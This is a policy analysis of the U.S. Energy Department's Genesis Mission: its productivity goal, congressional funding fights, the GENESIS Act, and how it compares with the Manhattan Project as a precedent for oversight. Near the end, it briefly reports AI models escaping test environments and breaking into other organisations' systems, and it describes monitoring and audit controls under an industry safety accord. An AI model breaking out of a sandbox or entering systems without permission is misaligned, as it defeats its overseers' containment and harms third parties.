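DOE has not publicly explained how it will measure its goal of doubling scientific productivity within a decade, and officials have described the goal in different ways. In June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), Gil spoke of doubling "the productivity and impact of America's trillion-dollar-a-year R&D engine". The trillion dollars includes research by private companies, most of which the Mission does not fund. In its July announcement, the White House described the goal as doubling research "output".

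If the country spent twice as much on research and got twice as many discoveries, its research output would double but its productivity would stay the same. For productivity to double in ten years, the results from each dollar would have to grow by about 7% a year. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a result, because AI can help researchers write many more papers without making more discoveries.

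In October DOE announced a "metascience initiative" to advance the goal. The announcement did not propose a measure, although metascience, the study of how research works, would be a natural place to develop one.

Individual projects may provide some evidence sooner. DOE requires the small teams it funded to measure whether AI gives them an advantage, and after about six months it decides whether each team may compete for a larger award. For the teams chosen in July, that decision comes after the first annual report was due. The teams' results could show where AI saves time or money, if DOE also publishes the results that show no savings.

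## December 2025 to December 2026: Congress and the money

The order gives Congress no role in the Mission, but the Mission needs Congress if it is to grow or reliably outlast this president. Congress controls the money and can pass a law to make the Mission permanent, change it or end it. Gil spent much of the first year asking for more money and for a law.

Those requests go to different committees. In the House, the Science Committee writes laws about DOE's research programmes, while the Appropriations Committee proposes how much money they get in each fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. A programme can therefore have the Science Committee's support and still get no extra money from the Appropriations Committee.

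### The hearing of 10 December 2025

The House Science Committee held a hearing on the Mission 16 days after Trump signed the order. Babin (2025), the committee's Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* that he also wanted to hear about DOE's recent reorganisation. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter on technology hearings, lists Gil as the only witness, so members heard no testimony from auditors or scientists outside the department.

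Gil's main argument was urgency. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he told members AI models were speeding up some work by factors of 100 to 10,000 compared with traditional systems, and that an adversary that adopted them first would be 1,000 times better, not 10% better. The second claim does not follow from the first. If simulations take up a tenth of a reactor project's schedule, making them instantaneous shortens the project by only a tenth, because engineers still have to build and test the reactor.

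Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, asked how long the programme would take and how to measure its success. Gil gave no timeframe, although DOE was promising to double the productivity of American science within a decade. He offered four measures: AI computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists were adopting them. The first two show what DOE has bought or prepared. Adoption is more informative, but scientists can adopt a convenient tool without making discoveries any faster.

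Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, asked about duplication, and Gil said every related agency had contacted DOE about avoiding it. Deborah Ross of North Carolina, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, was enthusiastic about the Mission but raised concerns about how the administration was treating DOE, which had to carry it out. She pointed to billions of dollars in terminated grants, the firing of "world-class scientists" and a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science for fiscal 2026.

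### Who paid for the first awards

DOE announced its $320 million in awards on the day of the hearing. Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, and four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud. Other awards supported AI research in high-energy physics, nuclear science and basic energy sciences. Zhang found that DOE had first opened some of the competitions in 2024, so the total includes both new work and programmes that the previous administration had planned.

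Part of the money came from the large tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025, almost five months before the order. It gave DOE $150 million for AI models for science, mainly to clean and prepare data, and gave the NNSA $115 million for AI. Babin credited the law with "helping to kickstart Genesis". DOE cited the law and "other DOE appropriations" in the announcement, which insideHPC reproduced in *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

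The regular budget for fiscal 2026 became law on 23 January 2026. Congress rejected the proposed cut and gave the Office of Science $8.25 billion, almost the same as the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* gives a total of $8.4 billion because it includes money that Congress moved from the 2021 infrastructure law.

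A steady budget protected the laboratories from the cut but left little money for a large new programme. DOE still opened its $293 million funding call in March. According to IFP, the Mission drew on both ordinary appropriations and laboratory-directed research funds, which laboratories set aside for their own scientists' ideas. Some researchers concluded that they were paying for the Mission.

### Did the Mission take money from other research?

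In the most specific accusation, Almeida (2026) wrote in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* that nuclear physicists learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third. By his account, operating accelerators and detectors used more than half of the programme's $866 million, and research grants had dropped 18% to about $196 million. DOE was then expected to take a further 10% from each Office of Science programme for the Mission. Physicists calculated that this would leave no money to renew the roughly one-third of grants that expired that year.

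Almeida gives no source for these figures, and he was writing for Granted, a company that sells AI software to grant applicants and benefits when they are worried. The claim that nothing was left depends on whether the 10% was a share of the whole programme or of the research grants alone. If the grants are of similar size, renewing a third of them would cost about $65 million. Ten per cent of the whole $866 million programme is $87 million, which would use up all the renewal money if DOE protected the funding for its machines. Ten per cent of the research grants is about $20 million, which would leave enough for most renewals.

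Congress does not seem to have caused the fall in grants. Taxpayers for Common Sense found that nuclear research got the largest increase in the Office of Science for fiscal 2026, $62 million. If "nuclear research" refers to the same programme, its grants shrank while its budget grew, because of rising operating costs, DOE's own choices or both.

Lockwood also understood that the $293 million came from other programme offices' research budgets. His account and IFP's make it likely that the Mission displaced some other work, but neither identifies the projects that lost money or shows that the losses were as large as Almeida reported.

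Gil rejected the reports of diversion in his November interview with Zhang. He and his critics could both be right, depending on what counts as diversion. Suppose DOE declines to renew a grant for rare-isotope experiments and gives the same sum to a team training a model on detector data. The money stays in nuclear physics, as Congress intended, but the isotope group has lost it to the Mission. DOE could resolve much of the argument by publishing, for each programme, what it spent on ordinary grants before and after the order and how much it moved to Mission awards.

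Almeida also argues, without relying on his figures, that a model of materials or nuclear reactions is only as good as the measurements behind it, and that those measurements come from the research groups that fear for their grants. Gil himself told the Science Committee that "the data is the heart of the equation". IFP, which wants Congress to fund the Mission, advised DOE to keep supporting ideas that come from laboratories and universities, because some fields lack the data or instruments for AI to help much.

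### The $1.2 billion request

The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request, dated 3 April 2026, made the physicists' fears more plausible. It asked for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which was to oversee the Mission and, according to IFP, support new AI supercomputers. It also proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget by $1.1 billion. The department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* nevertheless described AI, "particularly through the groundbreaking Genesis Mission", as a primary focus of the Office of Science.

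The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the request would cut advanced computing research by only 1% and fusion by 6%. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its budget, including a 76% cut to environmental modelling. What remained of the programme would concentrate on using AI and working with the Mission. Environmental scientists would have good reason to see this as a transfer of money to AI, regardless of how DOE had used the previous year's funds.

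Official accounts differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes it as money reallocated from the Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service, which is more precise about the legal source, says it would come from unspent balances under the 2021 infrastructure law. The committee probably described it as a reallocation because the new office's gain closely matched the Office of Science's loss.

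The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the budget on 20 May by 34 votes to 25. It rejected the new AI office and the cut to science. The table compares the main figures, most of which come from the Congressional Research Service. The House figure for the Office of Science comes from Kuo (2026) in *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. The figure for the fusion request comes from the House Science Committee.

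| Part of DOE | Fiscal 2026 law | Fiscal 2027 request | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of AI and Quantum | None | $1.2 billion | None |
| Office of Fusion | None | $10 million | None |
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.525 billion |
| Biological and environmental research (part of the Office of Science) | $854 million | $396 million | $800 million |
| NNSA | $25.4 billion | $32.8 billion | $27.1 billion |

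Wright created the AI and fusion offices on his own authority in November 2025. The House bill would keep both offices but give them no budgets of their own, which shows that a Secretary's power to reorganise does not extend to securing separate budgets for new offices.

*Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) reported that the bill would focus DOE more than ever on nuclear weapons, AI and computing. Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, said it included support for the Mission. The bill would provide that support by letting DOE pay for Mission work from existing programmes, under conditions.

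### The conditions in the House and Senate texts

According to Kuo, the House committee's report strongly supports the Mission's goals. But it directs DOE to ensure that Mission projects "align with the original purpose and intent of programs through which they are funded". Under that condition, money for nuclear physics could pay for a model that analyses particle collisions, but presumably not for a tool that speeds up building permits, even though the Mission's challenges include using AI to speed up permitting.

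The House text also restricts reprogramming, which means moving money to another purpose after Congress has appropriated it. DOE could not use reprogramming to start new programmes and would have to inform the committee promptly when it needed a change. It should reprogramme only when something unforeseen happens, "not for mere convenience or preference". The committee also asked DOE for timely factual information and answers to its inquiries. It said that DOE must not interfere with its communications with recipients of the money or penalise them for talking to the committee, so a laboratory scientist who believed that the Mission had taken her grant could tell the committee directly.

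A committee report is not a statute, but agencies usually follow it because the same members write their next budget. Kuo notes that the committee keeps DOE's reprogramming authority in the statute, so the limits on that authority would bind the department if the bill passed. The condition on Mission projects appears to be only in the report. None of the duties Kuo describes would require DOE to report on the Mission's results.

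Democrats wanted stronger guarantees about how DOE would spend the money. Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that wrote the bill, objected that it raised defence funding by 2% while cutting the rest, "where innovation happens", by 6%. She also asked for more transparency about how agencies spend what Congress gives them. The committee voted down amendments to force DOE to release funds and to reverse its termination of $9 billion in projects. A larger appropriation for the Mission only partly addresses the concerns of members who doubt that DOE will spend money as Congress directs.

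The Senate moved more slowly and in August had not begun formal work on any of its 12 spending bills, according to the American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*. Its Appropriations Committee released a draft for DOE in November. Wilkinson reports that the committee too turned down the $1.2 billion and recommended capping Mission-related work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million.

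The White House wanted $1.2 billion for one new office, whose remit included quantum computing, whereas the Senate figure is a maximum for work in three offices and does not by itself add any money. The maximum could still be useful to both sides of the diversion dispute. DOE would have explicit permission to spend a substantial sum on the Mission, and other researchers would know the most that the Mission could take from those offices.

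Congress has not agreed on a final bill, so DOE and its laboratories are running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps funding at fiscal 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December 2026. When Wilkinson wrote on 23 November, members were due back the following week and would have less than two weeks to reach a compromise. If they fail, they will have to extend the temporary funding or let DOE's annual appropriations lapse. An extension would keep existing projects going, but continuing resolutions usually bar agencies from starting new ones, so it would not help Gil expand the Mission.

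Gil told Wilkinson that DOE was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". His best evidence is the number of proposals DOE received, which he told Axios in June was more than 5,000, about two and a half times as many as for its next-largest funding call. DOE chose 278 teams in July, or roughly one for every 18 proposals. Some applicants, however, may have turned to the Mission because their usual grants were shrinking.

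### Turning the order into a statute

On 2 December 2025, soon after the order, House Republicans introduced a bill to make the Mission permanent. H.R. 6360 is titled the Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act. According to BillTrack50's *GENESIS Act* (2025), the first of its two sections gives the title and the second gives the order "the force and effect of law". The House sent the bill to the Science Committee the same day, and it was still there in March 2026.

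The bill would mainly make the order more durable. A later president could no longer revoke it just by signing a new order, and the Secretary's annual report would become a statutory duty. But if the text were enacted as written, Congress would still have no right to a copy of the report, and nobody would yet be required to test a model before its release or report a security failure.

Some provisions would already be out of date. Most of the order's deadlines have passed, and the Secretary would have a statutory duty to coordinate partnerships with the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post that David Sacks left in March 2026. Updating these provisions would require another act of Congress, whereas a president can amend an executive order quickly.

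The bill probably would not override conflicting laws, although BillTrack50's AI-written summary states that it would. Congress would also be enacting the order's qualifying phrases, so privacy statutes would probably still apply, and the Mission would still depend on separate appropriations.

Gil told Axios in June that Congress needed to appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan statute codifying the Mission, and that he was in "very active discussions" with members of both chambers. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, he called it a decade-long mission that would need Congress to last. Ten years will span at least two more presidential elections, and a programme that belongs to one party is an easy target for the other. The Biden administration's own plan for AI in science at DOE, called FASST, never got past the planning stage.

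In January 2026, H.R. 6360 had two Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025). Ross's remarks at the hearing suggest that Democrats could back an AI programme at DOE, a cause that IFP says has historically attracted both parties. Her reservation was about the accompanying cuts. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, similarly argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the Mission should be part of a larger research portfolio and should not replace other agencies' work.

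The administration has made that reservation hard to answer. According to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kratsios faced lawmakers' questions about research cuts on 22 July, the day the administration announced $5 billion in commitments from other agencies. He said that overall federal funding for science would fall in 2027. A Democrat who voted that summer to make the Mission permanent would have been protecting one programme while overall science funding was set to fall.

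A bipartisan bill could deal with this by both making the Mission permanent and protecting other research, and by sending the annual report to Congress. IFP suggests a quicker way to do part of this. Congress could ask for progress reports on concrete, measurable outcomes in the text accompanying a spending bill, and increase funding once DOE has set clear goals and a spending plan. Appropriators could do that in the bill they are now negotiating. Codifying the Mission will probably take longer, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and H.R. 6360 lapses with it unless both chambers pass it first.

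## How far the order is a precedent for a government AI project

A president who wanted the government to build the most capable general AI models, or to control those that companies build, would probably look to the Genesis order as a precedent. Its supporters treat it as a template for running a national AI project without nationalising anything. A sceptic could reply that the order concerns scientific models and has little bearing on frontier ones. Some critics see it as a warning about how much a president can start alone.

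### A template that leaves the companies private

In February 2026 Gil told an audience at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that AI would speed up research a hundredfold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), that speedup depends on access to the large AI computers that Silicon Valley's biggest companies own. The government could take over such machines or build its own, but the order relies mostly on persuading the companies to share theirs.

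IFP argues that DOE may do better to coordinate other people's work and absorb early risks than to compete with industry, which has put more than $100 billion into new data centres, far more than the government can match. The approach is also quick, since DOE signed its first memoranda within a month and needed no new statute.

Supporters also expect the method to spread. IFP suggests that the Interior Department could speed up offshore oil rig and wind turbine projects by adapting DOE's techniques for reactor projects. By July 2026 the White House was calling the Mission "a whole-of-government initiative".

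Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, suggest that the government could also learn how to oversee AI-driven science by running the Platform. Their main example is biology. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules on dangerous pathogen research and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and several were still unfinished that December. A federal system that joins biological data, AI models and automated laboratories would make those rules more urgent. But the rules might not apply to a private scientist who combines a federal model with privately funded laboratory work.

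Even sympathetic analysts doubt that the order can make other agencies cooperate. Jamison (2025) called the Mission "a bold and correct step" but warned that bureaucracy could bury it unless the administration required agencies to carry it out. Girishankar and Borges, in *The Genesis Mission: Can the United States’ Bet on AI Revitalize U.S. Science?*, add that sharing data takes legal agreements and trust, which no order can mandate. The first year supports using the order as a template for starting a programme, but it is weaker evidence that one department can lead the others.

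### A science programme that leaves frontier models alone

Those who doubt that the order is a precedent for a government AI project rely mainly on its text. Section 3 calls for "domain-specific foundation models", such as a model of proteins or of fusion plasmas. Companies supply general models like Claude and Gemini to the Mission through partnerships, after training them. Section 5(c) controls what a partner may do with federal data and computers. No clause covers how a partner trains its own model, what tests it runs or when it releases the model.

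Zhang Zhipeng (2025), in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, concludes that the American state has gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". Part of his evidence is weak. He reads section 3 as an instruction to the Secretary to secure access to companies' data, but the clause requires the Platform to offer its users "secure access" to datasets, some of them proprietary. At Oak Ridge, where DOE hosts a computer that AMD helped to pay for, the department looks more like a landlord. But "tenant" fairly describes its position with frontier models, which it uses on terms their owners set.

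The distinction between scientific and general models is less clear than this argument requires. Section 1 of the order aims for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and section 3 calls for enough computing power for large-scale training. Sokhansanj and Arnold also point out that the July 2025 spending law, which paid for some of the Mission's first awards, directs DOE to create "self-improving" AI models for uses such as chip design. A model that gets better at designing chips and improving itself might not remain a narrow scientific tool. DOE has concentrated on scientific models so far, but the order does not forbid it from training a general one.

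### A warning about programmes that begin by order

In the week Trump signed the order, the law and politics site CAFE published an essay, *Is America Really at War Over AI?*, which argues that big science programmes normally go through Congress. The Human Genome Project began after the director of the National Institutes of Health testified to Congress in 1987 and Congress agreed to fund the work. Congress also passed several authorisation acts for Apollo. Trump instead started Genesis by executive order, chose partners and left the commercial terms until later.

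The order's reporting rules strengthen this case. A later president could use an order of the same form for something more dangerous than materials research, and that order would give Congress no right to be told about it.

CAFE also asks whether a programme this large legally requires an act of Congress. That is the weaker part of its argument, because DOE is using powers that older statutes gave it. The essay cites the money that Congress gave the BRAIN Initiative, a neuroscience programme, in the 21st Century Cures Act. This example counts against the argument, because Barack Obama had announced the initiative in 2013, more than three years before the act passed. Presidents often begin a programme and ask Congress to support it afterwards. The stronger complaint is that DOE could redirect existing research money to Genesis while Congress was still deciding.

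### The Manhattan Project and the law that followed it

The administration compared the Mission to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Trump's order uses the Manhattan Project, and CAFE found it telling that the comparison was to a weapons programme rather than a civilian one like Apollo. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) calls the Mission "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program".

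The Manhattan Project was a military command run by the Army Corps of Engineers. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942 and could acquire land, set priorities and overrule scientists. Companies and universities did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, and the University of California employed the staff at Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and what they produced.

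Groves kept most workers from knowing more than their own jobs required. The War Department hid the cost, about $2 billion, in its ordinary budget with help from a few congressional leaders. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war spending, dropped an inquiry into the project at the request of the Secretary of War. He did not receive a full briefing until April 1945, when he was president.

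Congress replaced this arrangement with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. Five civilian commissioners, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, took over from the army at the start of 1947. The act gave the government ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could produce it.

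The act also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed" and report to Congress twice a year. Secrecy remained strict, and disclosing atomic secrets could carry the death penalty in the worst cases. Congress could supervise a secret programme without publishing its secrets because a small group of members from both parties had a legal right to be informed.

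| | Manhattan Project | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Genesis order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | An army general | Five civilian commissioners | The Secretary of Energy and the APST |
| Legal basis | Wartime powers | A dedicated statute | An executive order resting on older statutes |
| Who owns the central technology | The government | The government, by law | Companies own the frontier models |
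| What Congress learns | A few leaders knew | A joint committee had a right to know | The order gives Congress no right to know |
| Secrecy | Almost complete | Strict, with a duty to inform the joint committee | Open science alongside classified work |

The Mission shares the wartime project's reliance on contractors and, like the 1946 commission, has civilian leaders. But it lacks Groves's power to command, government ownership of the technology and the joint committee, and it was not created in wartime. Girishankar and Borges call Genesis "an institutional experiment" in coordinating American research without emergency powers. They think Vannevar Bush, the wartime science chief who in 1945 proposed a system of federal support for universities and industry, is a better comparison. Bush could build new institutions, but Gil has to persuade existing ones to change.

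The Mission shares a flaw with the 1946 system. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics came to doubt that it could do both. In 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Secretary of Energy similarly promotes the Mission, runs it and reports on its performance.

### The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project

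A year before the order, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something much closer to a government project to build frontier AI. MeriTalk reported that the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, published on 19 November 2024, was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority.

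According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission's plan would have given leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding. It would not have nationalised them, so on ownership it was closer to Genesis than to the Manhattan Project. It differed from Genesis in its goal, since the order never mentions AGI, and the commission wanted Congress to set up and pay for the programme.

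On the day the proposal appeared, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* (2024) that the commission had called for a race to superintelligent AI on "threadbare evidence". His criticism would apply more to the order's opening, which describes a "race for global technology dominance", than to its list of work on reactors, materials and the electricity grid.

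Neither the commissioners nor their critics appear to have publicly judged Genesis against the 2024 proposal. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who were the commission's chair and vice chair by November 2026, discussed the recommendation with Axios (2025) nine months before Trump signed the order. The chapter titles in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) mention China's use of data and its bid to control AI "from wafer to weights", but not the Mission. If the commissioners did make the comparison, they could reasonably conclude that Congress had not taken their advice, since it has created no AGI programme and the House Appropriations Committee refused to fund even a separate AI office at DOE.

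### Frontier companies get a separate agreement

The administration used other instruments to act on frontier models in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed a cybersecurity order that asks developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The review is voluntary. In September a coalition of advocacy groups complained that the review's rules were confidential and asked Trump to publish them, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

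On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House later listed xAI under SpaceX. All the companies except Meta had already signed memoranda with DOE. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. If a company is training a model that might help someone attack computer networks, for example, its controls should monitor for that ability during training and after release, and stop the model from breaking into systems itself. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and both the team and the auditor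 report to an independent committee of the company's board.

Real incidents prompted the point about break-ins. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord allows that Congress or regulators might eventually make its measures binding. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president presented it as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them.

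The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after the companies met Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a first board review by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

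These agreements are good evidence for the sceptic's reading. The administration wrote a separate accord and gave the follow-up to a task force whose leaders come from outside DOE. If it had regarded Genesis as its way of governing frontier companies, it could have put safety conditions in DOE's agreements with them. Kratsios attended the December meeting and leads the Mission from the White House, so he could carry lessons from one to the other, but he has no formal duty to do so.

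### If the government trained a frontier model

Suppose a new president in 2029 told DOE to train a general model as capable as any company's best. The Genesis order would partly help, since DOE would have supercomputers, scientific data and a network of partners. But DOE would have no right to any company's model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) or training methods, so it would have to bargain for them or develop its own.

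The order is therefore a much better precedent for a government that wants to use the best models than for one that wants to control how companies make them. In the dispute with Anthropic, for example, Trump could tell agencies to stop using Claude, but the company still owned the model.

The president or the Secretary could halt DOE's training run, but the order does not assign anyone to look for reasons to halt it. The accord would not fill that gap, because it covers only the companies that signed it, and DOE is not one of them. A frontier model trained by the government could have fewer promised safety checks than a similar model from Google, unless DOE adopted its own. Stopping the government's run would also leave the companies free to continue, whereas in 1945 a president could have ended the whole American bomb programme with one instruction, because the government owned all of it.

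Congress would probably know that the project existed, because officials have promoted Genesis in public from the start and large budget requests are hard to hide outside classified programmes. CAFE's comparison with wartime secrecy goes too far on this point. But Congress has no guaranteed source of information about what the project's model can do, since the Genesis report goes to the president and the accord's auditors report to company boards.

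Elections can partly make up for this. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), and committee chairs from the opposing party have more reason to demand answers. The 1946 act gave members of both parties a right to information, whichever party held the majority.

A president who disliked the Mission could revoke the order and stop requesting money for the project, unless Congress had first written it into law. The computers and datasets would remain. Some company pledges would also still be in effect, such as Nvidia's five-year pledge, which would run into 2031, but a new administration might not want to use them.

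Expanding the project would be nearly as easy. A president who wanted the Department of Energy to move from scientific models to a frontier model could begin by amending the Genesis order, provided that the department's existing powers and budget covered the work. By contrast, when Dwight Eisenhower wanted to let private companies own nuclear reactors, he needed Congress to change the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it did in 1954 after hearings and a long debate.
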